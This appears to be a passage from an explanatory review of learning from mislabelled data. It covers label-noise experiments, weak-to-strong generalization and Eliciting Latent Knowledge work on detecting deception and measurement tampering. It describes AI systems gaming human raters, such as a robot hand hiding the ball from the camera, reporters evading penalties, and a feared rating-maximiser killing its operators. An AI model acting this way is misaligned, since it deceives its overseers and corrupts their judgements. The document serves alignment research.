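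The audit also suggests that larger networks learn more of the patterns that match wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues took the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label, and scored 34 existing networks against both the original, wrong labels and the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. None of the networks had trained on these images, so they could match the wrong labels only through some pattern that also holds in other images. The same reversal appeared among 13 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

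The reversal is less dramatic than it looks, partly because a network's answer cannot match both the wrong label and the corrected one, so a high score on the original labels limits the score on the corrected ones. The selection of images also favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design. The algorithm flagged images on which ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label, and this group contains only those where the workers agreed with the prediction. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) warn in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that a model-based clean-up, including their own, may favour networks similar to the one used for the cleaning.

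Northcutt and colleagues did not determine the cause. Large networks may fit the errors in the training labels more closely, or designers may have kept the designs that scored best on the uncorrected validation set. On the complete test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the networks' ranking. But they estimated that ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 if the share of such errors rose from about 3% to about 9%, and many private datasets may have an error rate at least that high.

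### Fakes that look more real than the real thing

In most of these errors, people misclassify items that were not made to imitate another class. With deliberate imitations, people can apply a label more often to the imitations than to real members of the class. In experiments by Elizabeth Miller and colleagues, published in 2023, people judged AI-generated faces of White people to be human more often than photographs of real White people. On Rupert's frequency theory, the label "human" would then refer to the generated faces, since people apply it to them at a higher rate.

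As with the detection rates for banknotes, an average doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly across the fakes or concentrated on some of them. If people perform at chance and call generated faces human half the time, each face may fool half of them, and a network trained on their judgements would learn to give each face a probability of about 50% of being human. The average would be the same if half of the faces fooled 90% of people and the rest fooled 10%, but a network could then learn to classify the first group as human with high confidence, provided that those faces share a recognisable trait, such as unusually regular features.

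Telling these cases apart takes several judgements of the same item, ideally from different people and on different days. Chew and colleagues applied their statistical model to a language dataset with several annotators and found that difficult items, personal habits and passing circumstances all contributed to the errors. Even without such analysis, if people call generated faces human more than half the time overall, a majority must be misjudging at least some of the faces.

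### Networks that withstand heavy noise

Some of the best-known experiments on bad labels seem to show that they do networks little harm. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies with random labels.

| Images | Random labels for each correct one | Accuracy on correctly labelled test images |
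|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | Over 70% (right class among the top five answers) |

Counting the labels makes the results less surprising. With ten classes, a tenth of the random labels are right by chance. At 20 random labels per correct one, each image has 21 labels, of which about three are right and two go to each of the nine wrong classes. The right label is still the most common, even though most of the labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the wrong labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, leaving a small but steady push towards the right answer.

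Because this push is small, the network needs more data to learn from it. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Larger networks coped better than small ones, even though they reproduced more of the errors in the audit. Both results would be expected if larger networks are better at finding the most common label for each kind of image. That label was always right in these experiments but sometimes wrong in the audit.

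Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that were not spread evenly. They kept 20 noisy labels for each correct one but directed more of them to particular wrong classes, such as the digits that a network most often confuses with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label became almost as common as the right one, and it fell to roughly half when the two were equally common. They did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the right one. The errors also depended only on an image's class, so no particular style of 4, for instance, was always labelled 9.

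In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. With ten classes, this limit is 90%, close to where the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' network collapsed.

### Networks trained on people's own errors

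Chong and colleagues compared artificial noise with errors that people had made. They used 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts had tagged every word with its part of speech. Crowd workers had later tagged the same tweets, so each tag that differed from the experts' gave the researchers a human error to put into the data. Some versions of the data contained a random selection of these errors, some contained all the errors of particular workers, and some contained the crowd's majority answers where those were wrong. The researchers trained a language model on each version, with between 0% and 20% of the labels wrong. They then measured its accuracy against the experts' labels and against test labels with the same kind of errors. An engineer would normally see only the second measurement.

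When the errors were evenly spread or depended only on the word's class, the model's true accuracy stayed high. With the more realistic human errors, true accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors grew, while measured accuracy appeared to rise.

A further set of tests shows both directions. In each row, the model had trained on labels with the same kind of errors.

| Data and errors | Share of errors | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
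|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, added errors | 5% | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| Product reviews, added errors | 5% | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| Tweets, errors of individual workers | 5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Tweets, errors of the crowd's majority | 20% | 89.3% | 82.0% |

In the first three rows, the model is better than it looks, because it often gives the right answer where the test label is wrong. In the last row, it is worse than it looks. Individual workers' errors also came from people, so human errors do not always make a model look better than it is; it matters whether many people make the same error.

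The last row can also be used to estimate how many of the crowd's errors the model learned, assuming that 20.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in the collection as a whole. The model agreed with the crowd on 89.3% of words, but the crowd was right on only 79.5%, so the model must have repeated the crowd's error on at least 9.8% of words, which is nearly half of all the errors. Measured accuracy is 7.3 points above true accuracy, so the errors the model repeated exceed those it corrected by 7.3% of words. Repeated and corrected errors together cannot exceed 20.5% of words, so the model repeated the crowd's error on at most 13.9% of words, or about two-thirds of the errors. Its true accuracy was only slightly higher than the 79.5% that a perfect copy of the crowd would have had.

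Automatic cleaning made little difference in this case. Chong and colleagues ranked the validation and test labels by the loss of several models and corrected the most suspicious ones. Measured accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.5%, while true accuracy stayed at 82.0%. Using the experts' labels to choose the best of 40 training runs raised true accuracy only to 82.1%. Choosing among the models could not fix the problem because they were all trained on labels that contained the errors.

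Cook and Klaw (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, report a similar effect with artificial errors in image data. When they put the same systematic errors into the training and validation labels, validation accuracy stayed high even with 25% of the labels wrong. They don't name the dataset or the network, and one of them works for a labelling company, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

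### Learning from a weaker model

The labeller can also be a model. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small language model learned a task and labelled new examples, and a larger one then trained on those labels. The set-up imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. If the larger model learned only to predict its supervisor's labels, it would make the same errors. It generally did better than its supervisor but still reproduced many of the supervisor's errors.

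Readers of the study have tried to estimate how many from rough figures in its graphs. On language tasks with two possible answers, the weak model was right about 60% of the time. A larger, mid-sized model gave the same answer on about 90% of the items the weak model got right and about 70% of those it got wrong.

| Out of 100 items | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that the weak model got right | 54 | 6 |
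| 40 that the weak model got wrong | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 66 | 34 |

One interpretation is that the larger model made 28 of its 34 errors because it had learned its supervisor's mistakes, which would make copying the main limit on its accuracy.

Some questions are simply hard, so two models may get the same one wrong without either having learned the error from the other, especially if their designs are similar. To measure copying, the larger model should be compared with the same model trained on correct labels. If that model still got 20 of the 40 items wrong (the 20 is invented for illustration), copying would explain only about 8 of the 34 errors. When the two models are about the same size, they agree almost completely, but copying may explain almost none of their shared errors, because the larger one would have made much the same errors if trained on correct labels.

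The graphs also show that the larger model repeats its supervisor's errors less often as the difference in size between them grows. Optimists infer that more capable models learn to ignore a supervisor's mistakes. But fewer of the questions may also be hard for more capable models, in which case copying might still limit their performance just as much.

For the tweets, difficulty alone cannot explain why the crowd's errors lowered true accuracy more than random errors did. The words were equally hard in every version of the data, and only the labels changed. True accuracy fell as the crowd's errors replaced the experts' labels, but it stayed high when the same share of errors was random.

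In an appendix, the OpenAI study reports that the larger model learned many more of its supervisor's errors when it could easily predict them. These errors are closer to those in the banknote case, provided that a network can easily detect whatever makes a fake convincing. A weak model's mistakes are often scattered and hard to predict, so its student may do better than a classifier trained on the cashiers' labels.

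Later theoretical work also finds that the supervisor limits the stronger model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the main constraints as the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and finds that too much training makes the stronger model overfit the weak model's labels. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the stronger model improves on the weaker one by at least the amount by which the two disagree. This guarantees no improvement on items where they agree completely, and a classifier that has learned to accept every convincing fake agrees completely with the cashiers about those fakes.

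### The dispute over predictable errors

These experiments have become evidence in an argument about advanced AI. Developers train many systems on human ratings. In a list of dangers published by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, Yudkowsky argued that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes those errors. A system that learns the ratings faithfully will learn what people approve of, which differs from what is good for them. In his view, a sufficiently powerful system that sought the highest possible ratings would kill its operators.

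In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the optimist Simplicia uses the robustness experiments to question this argument. She finds it plausible as philosophy, but networks can learn to recognize digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, so she asks why biased ratings should lead to catastrophe rather than just slightly worse performance.

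Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument replied that in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the right label was always at least as common as any other. If 20% of the 1s in a training set are labeled "7", a network will learn to give "7" a probability of about 20% and will still answer "1". Its accuracy on 1s should barely change until the two labels are equally common, drop to about half at that point, and approach zero once "7" is more common. Rolnick and colleagues' results follow this curve as far as the drop at the tie. They did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the right one, which are the cases the argument is about.

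The critics replied that Yudkowsky's claim is too broad as he worded it, because labelling 40% of the 1s as "7" is also a regular error that anyone can describe in a few words, yet it does little harm. They also pointed out that accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as noise increased, even though the right label remained the most common throughout. On the defenders' account, accuracy should have stayed constant. It probably fell because noisier data require more correctly labelled examples, and Rolnick and colleagues kept that number fixed. Accuracy could therefore fall well before any wrong label became as common as the right one.

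The first point seems right, but it narrows the claim without refuting it. A regular error harms a classifier only if it is also the usual response to some recognisable kind of item, as the crowd's errors on the tweets were.

The majority threshold applies to a classifier that picks the most likely label. For a system that searches for the output with the highest predicted rating, what matters is whether raters approve bad outputs more often than good ones. Suppose raters approve 85% of good answers and 90% of one kind of misleading answer. Most ratings of the good answers are correct, but the system will still select the misleading ones. If raters approved only 40% of the misleading answers, it would select the good ones. Even a very rare kind of error can matter, because the search may find it, and average accuracy on a test set is a poor measure of this risk.

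In a 2017 study by Dario Amodei and colleagues, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Optimists reply that this system learned from ratings alone, whereas a language model first learns from a vast amount of text. Developers then use ratings to adjust the model, often with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Optimists therefore expect some flattery from such models but not elaborate deception.

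Their opponents think that the earlier training could make the problem worse. A model trained on much of the internet has already learned a good deal about what people find convincing and where they go wrong, so it can predict the raters' errors more easily. In the OpenAI study, strong models copied the most errors when those errors were easy to predict. The labels in that study came from a small model, though, and it is still uncertain how far the finding applies to human raters.

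## Inductive biases that could favour the intended concept

The dispute over pre-trained models is about which concepts their earlier training makes them prefer. When the training set contains no convincing fakes, the intended concept and the disjunction fit the labels equally well, so a preference for the intended concept can decide between them. But if the set includes convincing fakes labelled as real, the disjunction fits better, and the preference has to outweigh the labels.

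### Simplicity

"Genuine" sounds simpler than "genuine or convincingly faked", so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses might choose it. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by favouring the hypothesis with the smallest total length in bits. This total is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of a message that gives the labels to someone who already knows the hypothesis and can see the notes. The message only has to correct the labels that the hypothesis gets wrong, so none is needed if it predicts every label.

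Suppose a learner adopts the intended concept and treats the labellers' errors as random. Genuine notes always have the label "real", so their labels cost nothing. A fake has the label "real" a quarter of the time, and stating which label it has costs on average

0.25 log₂(1/0.25) + 0.75 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.811 bits.

Since 40% of the notes are fakes, the average over all notes is 0.4 × 0.811, or about 0.32 bits per label. The same method gives the other figures.

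| Training set | Intended concept, bits per label | Disjunctive concept, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Consistent errors | 0.32 | 0 |
| No convincing fakes | 0 | 0 |

With random errors, the labels already favour the intended concept, and a preference for simplicity favours it further. If the errors are consistent, each note adds 0.32 bits to the total description length under the intended concept and nothing under the disjunctive one. A disjunctive concept that takes 1,000 extra bits to state therefore gives the shorter total after about 3,080 notes. Without convincing fakes, neither total grows, so the intended concept's stays 1,000 bits shorter however large the training set becomes.

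When errors are rarer, overturning the preference takes more notes but fewer errors. Suppose a third of all notes are fakes and only one note in 10,000 is a convincing fake. The intended concept then needs about 0.0013 bits per label to record the errors, and it remains preferred for about 760,000 notes. Those notes include about 76 convincing fakes, compared with 308 in the earlier case. Fewer errors are enough because specifying which note each one affects takes more bits when errors are rarer.

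Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that this bias helps a model ignore some of its raters' errors but not the systematic ones, because a simple habit such as agreeing with the user can account for many flawed ratings.

"Genuine" may also not be the simpler concept for a banknote classifier. Whether a note is genuine depends on who printed it, which the classifier has to infer from details such as the watermark. "Looks genuine" may need only the most noticeable features. In that case, a bias towards simplicity would favour the wrong concept even without labelling errors.

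The length of a concept also depends on the language used to describe it. A language with one short word for "passes as genuine" makes the disjunctive concept short. Theorists usually measure complexity by the shortest computer program that produces an object. Changing the programming language alters all such lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than 1,000 bits. For a language model, the relevant vocabulary comes from its earlier training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) measures description length under the pre-trained model, so anything to which the model already assigns high probability counts as simple.

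### A separate model of the labeller

A learner could also adopt a third hypothesis, which combines the intended concept with a description of the labellers: notes are either genuine or fake, and labellers cannot recognise convincing fakes. This hypothesis predicts every label, so each label takes 0 bits to encode, as with the disjunctive concept. Engineers could then keep the part about banknotes and drop the part about labellers, but this is difficult because the labels don't show where one part ends and the other begins.

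Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this difficulty in the related problem of working out what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. So even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour rules out no reward function.

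A preference for simplicity might be expected to eliminate such contrived explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it favours them. Three of them fit any behaviour:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to do anything but what they do, and always picks the worst action.

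Any explanation that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A short program can turn that description into any of these three explanations, so they are all close to the minimum length. The right explanation is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this only informally. The right explanation is also nearly the same length as one in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way.

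In the banknote example, the labels correspond to the behaviour, the concept to the reward function, and the labellers' errors to the planner. The explanation in which people want exactly what they do corresponds to the disjunctive concept, where "real" means whatever the labellers call real, so they never make a mistake. The explanation with opposite goals corresponds to a concept where "real" means "counterfeit" and the labellers get it backwards.

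Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. The bank could supply one by specifying that labellers judge notes only by eye and are trying to accept those that the central bank would honour. A pre-trained model may also have learned such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, and many texts record these judgements. The simplicity argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and a model trained on human text might have a vocabulary in which the ordinary explanation of a mistake is unusually short.

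Harris and colleagues tried a version of the third hypothesis in which engineers write the description of the labeller. During training, each prompt describes the flaws of whoever will score the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an evaluator without those flaws. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in three.

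This task is easier than the banknote problem. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more than agreeing, so the model had practised the right behaviour during training. In another experiment, the model trained on articles with either a progressive or a conservative slant. When asked for unbiased writing, it gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same articles and 82.0% before any of this training. The two slants were opposed, and the desired behaviour lay between them. The banknote problem has neither advantage, because the cashiers all accept the same fakes.

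### Structure in the inputs

In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that in many datasets the class causes the input, so the distribution of inputs contains information about the classes that the labels lack. The number on a house, for example, determines what a photograph of the number plate shows. Their method trains a model of how the data arose, in which the true class and a few other factors, such as lighting, produce an image, and the image and class together produce the label. In a demonstration on data forming two interlocking crescents, with 45% of the labels wrong, the method recovered both crescents, whereas Co-teaching did not.

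A banknote's origin also determines how it looks. If the convincing fakes all came from one workshop, they might share a flaw in the ink that no cashier notices, and a model of this kind could put them in a group of their own. But the model would still need to learn which class the group belongs to, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs alone can't reveal this. Their method assigns classes to clusters using examples whose labels seem reliable, which it selects with Co-teaching. The convincing fakes have a low loss and the label "real", so the method would class their group as real.

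The result could be different if the model had only two groups. If the convincing fakes shared more with the crude ones than with genuine notes, all 40 fakes would form one group. Since 30 of them would be labelled "fake", the classifier would learn the intended concept despite the 10 errors. But counterfeiters try to make their notes resemble genuine ones, so relying on this grouping is risky. If the training set contains no convincing fakes, the model cannot form a group for them and can at most detect that a new note fits neither of its existing groups.

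More recent methods also rely on assumptions, though different ones. *MIND* (2026) constrains the network's internal representation of each item and assumes that all the errors come from a combination of a few error patterns, each with its own transition matrix. Even under this assumption, it is impossible to tell whether a note that always gets the label "real" is genuine. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), the true error rates under class-conditional noise are also unidentifiable without restrictions on what the members of each class can look like.

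### Natural classes

Members of some categories, such as species and minerals, share many properties. A learner that prefers such natural classes might exclude "diamond or convincing fake", because diamond and glass have little in common apart from their appearance. This preference would provide the list of kinds that Rupert's frequency theory needs. It would favour "diamond" if both concepts fitted the training labels equally well. But if some convincing fakes were labelled "diamond", the preference would have to outweigh those labels, as would a preference for simplicity.

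Christiano and colleagues suggest that natural classes could also make the intended concept shorter to state. It may be enough for a learner to specify something rare, hard and sparkly from the earth's mantle and then search for a category that fits, rather than store everything people know about diamonds. Other facts about diamonds would follow as predictions, which could confirm that the search had found the right category. The method needs a specification that excludes "what people take for a diamond", and Christiano and colleagues are not sure that one always exists.

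A preference for natural classes doesn't help if the intended concept is not a natural class. Genuine banknotes share a maker and legal status, but a very good copy could have almost all the same physical properties. The retailer's intended concept depends on what cashiers happen to notice, so this preference would make its classifier worse.

There may also be more than one natural class to choose from. The domestic ferrets that ImageNet labels "black-footed ferret" are as natural a class as the black-footed ones, and they fit the labels much better. A preference for natural classes would therefore strengthen the mistake.

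### Concepts that a model already has

A model may already represent the intended concept for reasons unrelated to the labels. In Christiano and colleagues' diamond example, a predictor receives camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a plan replaces the diamond with a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor probably represents the swap internally, even though nobody could detect it from the footage. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

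The analysis assumes that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Two kinds of reporter could then learn to answer the question.

The direct translator calculates the people's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports whether the diamond is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. The translator corresponds to the intended concept, and the simulator to "looks genuine to the labellers".

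Even a single labelling mistake favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake while the translator contradicts it. An inductive bias towards the translator would provide some margin for error. In the calculation for rare errors, for instance, a 1,000-bit advantage was enough to offset about 76 wrong labels. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues explain that this is why they concentrate on finding such a bias. Until they know how large the margin could be, they cannot say how accurate the labels must be. The appendix also suggests four ways of reducing the harm from mistakes:

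- Penalise an answer only if people judge it clearly worse than an alternative, so that small or arbitrary differences don't count.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong, and let people decline to answer when they are unsure.
- Use learning methods that need fewer examples, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake.
- Find the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter, and check them or throw them out.

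Methods that need fewer examples risk making the simulator easier to learn, because a reporter might learn quickly by reusing whatever the predictor has learned about human behaviour.

These remedies suit very rare mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues discuss error rates as low as one in a billion. The remedies would help less with the banknotes. Cashiers are sure that convincing fakes are genuine, so they would judge the correct answer clearly worse. The convincing fakes are also a tenth of the data, too many to treat as outliers. A critic could help by persuading cashiers to leave the doubtful notes unlabelled, but the remaining labels would then fit both concepts equally well.

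### Penalties that might separate the two reporters

Since the reporters can give identical answers in training, Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties based on how a reporter arrives at its answers. They tested each penalty by trying to describe a situation in which training would still favour the simulator.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if its definitions of things like diamonds are simpler than the simulator's model of human reasoning. These definitions grow longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The translator has to store the exact pattern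 of cells that makes up each object, whereas the simulator needs only the rules that people use for objects, so the simulator is simpler when the patterns are large enough.

A preference for fast computation has a similar problem. The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to infer from the footage what a person would believe. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, extracting the truth may take longer than inferring the person's belief.

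A more specific penalty would discourage the reporter from using results that the predictor computes late. This would count against the simulator, which needs the footage, because the predictor computes the footage last. However, the penalty can fail if a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond and only later decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either one will sometimes finish sooner than the translator, and will say that the stolen diamond is safe.

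Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The translator depends on the internal details of one predictor, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. But a simulator could include a test for the expected predictor and give nonsensical answers with all others. This test is simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation based on a few physical laws would.

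Comparing answers across many situations might reveal the simulator. In one example, plans with a certain innocent-looking feature lead to tampering with the camera 49% of the time and to a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe about 50% of the time. People do not know that the feature makes tampering likely and consider the two explanations equally probable. The reporters would then give the following answers.

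| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although nothing in the world prevents this. Penalising such correlations would favour the translator. But a reporter could learn which correlations people check and adjust its answers to avoid the penalty, and this might still take less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive.

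In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, held a contest for better ideas. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, and said that the situations in the counterexamples may or may not arise in practice. ARC received 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* gave a counterexample to each main type. Many entrants wanted to reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, since accurate answers should be useful. But a reporter could encode the same information in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Another proposal required similar answers whenever the predictor's internal states are similar. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning.

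### Reading the truth from inside a network

The counterexamples describe predictors that could exist. To find out what actual networks do, researchers train probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had deliberately trained to make systematic errors. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a wrong but consistent rule when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, Bob's rule accepted an answer only if its first digit was one too high. Combining eight base models with 12 datasets produced 96 such models.

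Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. On Bob's prompts, probes in the network's middle layers mostly still detected the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

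Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's answers and probes trained on Alice's. A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest ones for testing. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on Alice's (0.87).

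These results show that training on consistent errors does not necessarily remove information about the correct answer from a network. But the quirky models were also trained on correct labels, with a name in the prompt indicating which standard applied. A classifier trained only on the cashiers' labels does not get this additional training. If it has never learned to distinguish convincing fakes from genuine notes, a probe cannot find that distinction in the network.

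Even if the network does distinguish them, a probe may not learn the intended concept. If only genuine notes and crude fakes have reliable labels, "genuine" and "looks genuine to cashiers" fit the probe's training data equally well. Which one the probe learns then depends on its inductive bias, including which layer it reads. The experiments on quirky models suggest that this bias can favour the intended concept.

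### Elicitation without labels

Another approach avoids labels altogether and relies on logic. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, recorded a model's internal activity for each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p₁ and p₂, make

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

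as small as possible. The first term is small if exactly one answer counts as true, and the second prevents the probe from always settling on 50%. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than simply asking the model. It also remained accurate when prompts led the model to give wrong answers.

This method uses no labels, so it cannot learn human errors from them. But "people believe this" satisfies the formula just as "this is true" does, because people who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation. The formula also does not determine whether a high score means true or false. On the quirky models, probes of this kind recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's, even though this gave them more unlabelled data.

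Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have the model label a whole dataset so that its labels support one another. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of labels the score

U = αP − I,

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label that best fits the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

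On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, the generated labels worked as well as correct ones. The algorithm also identified the gender of a blog post's author with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human judges. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains such methods as a form of simplicity bias, because labels that support one another have a short description under the pre-trained model.

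This explanation also implies that the method finds only concepts that are already natural to the model for the task. Wen and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Mentioning the sun was not a natural measure of poetic quality for the model, and the algorithm did no better than chance. The method would also fail to find a bank's definition of "genuine" if that definition were unusual.

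The problem is harder when the model has the intended concept but another concept is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised elicitation methods look too reliable, because truth is the most prominent feature in those datasets. They built datasets where it is not. In one, each political statement was either true or false and leaned either left or right, and the prompt said which of the two properties to detect. Most methods detected the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. In another, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random, which also reduced accuracy. Probes trained on easy questions with correct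 labels had similar trouble.

For the banknotes, the more prominent concept could well be "looks genuine". Pre-training data contain much evidence about what people believe, and Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth. The methods they tested also did worse when nearly all the training examples belonged to one class, as they would in a random sample of banknotes. When some questions had no definite answer, the methods did not reliably show low confidence.

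Using several methods at once may help. Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if even one of them reports tampering. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several label-free probes, and also mixing label-free training with correct labels on easier questions. Both sometimes improved the results, but not reliably.

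Mallen and colleagues had more success with the less ambitious goal of detecting when a model's answer might be wrong, without working out the right one. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for other questions departed from it. The best version ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. A bank could use such a detector to choose notes for closer inspection, provided that its classifier processes convincing fakes differently from genuine notes in at least some layers.

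## Data designs that separate the candidate concepts

A bank can change its training data instead of relying on its classifier's inductive bias to determine which concept the classifier learns. More labels of the same kind won't help, so the new data must include information that the cashiers' labels lack, such as a record of where each note came from.

### Making the fakes

If the bank makes some convincing fakes itself, it can label them by their origin, so their misleading appearance can't affect the labels. It can label genuine notes the same way by taking them straight from the printing works.

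The number of home-made fakes the bank needs depends on the labels it already has. If the training set has no convincing fakes and the bank adds ten home-made ones labelled "fake", the disjunctive concept conflicts with ten labels and the intended concept with none. If the set already contains the original ten labelled "real", the intended concept starts out conflicting with ten labels. Unless the bank first removes the wrong labels, it then needs more than ten home-made fakes, or more than 1,000 for a set of 10,000 notes.

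This assumes that the bank's fakes look like the counterfeiters' fakes. If a classifier can tell the two groups apart, it can match every label by accepting the counterfeiters' fakes and rejecting the bank's. For example, if all the bank's fakes come from one printer, the classifier may learn to recognise that printer's ink, and the concept "genuine, or convincingly faked on some other printer" would fit every label. Using many printers and papers makes such shortcuts harder to learn but can't rule them out.

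Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned Christiano and colleagues' diamond example into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that represents the vault and contains a diamond object. A protector and a robber then act on the vault, for example by swapping the diamond for a rock of the same hardness. Running the program shows whether the diamond is still there, however good the decoy. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 simple and 76 harder templates for these actions, and left a quarter of the harder ones out of each version of the dataset. Their detectors did about as well on programs built from the missing actions as on familiar ones. This suggests that detection can carry over to new kinds of fake, but the same people wrote all the templates, and other fakes may use methods they didn't think of.

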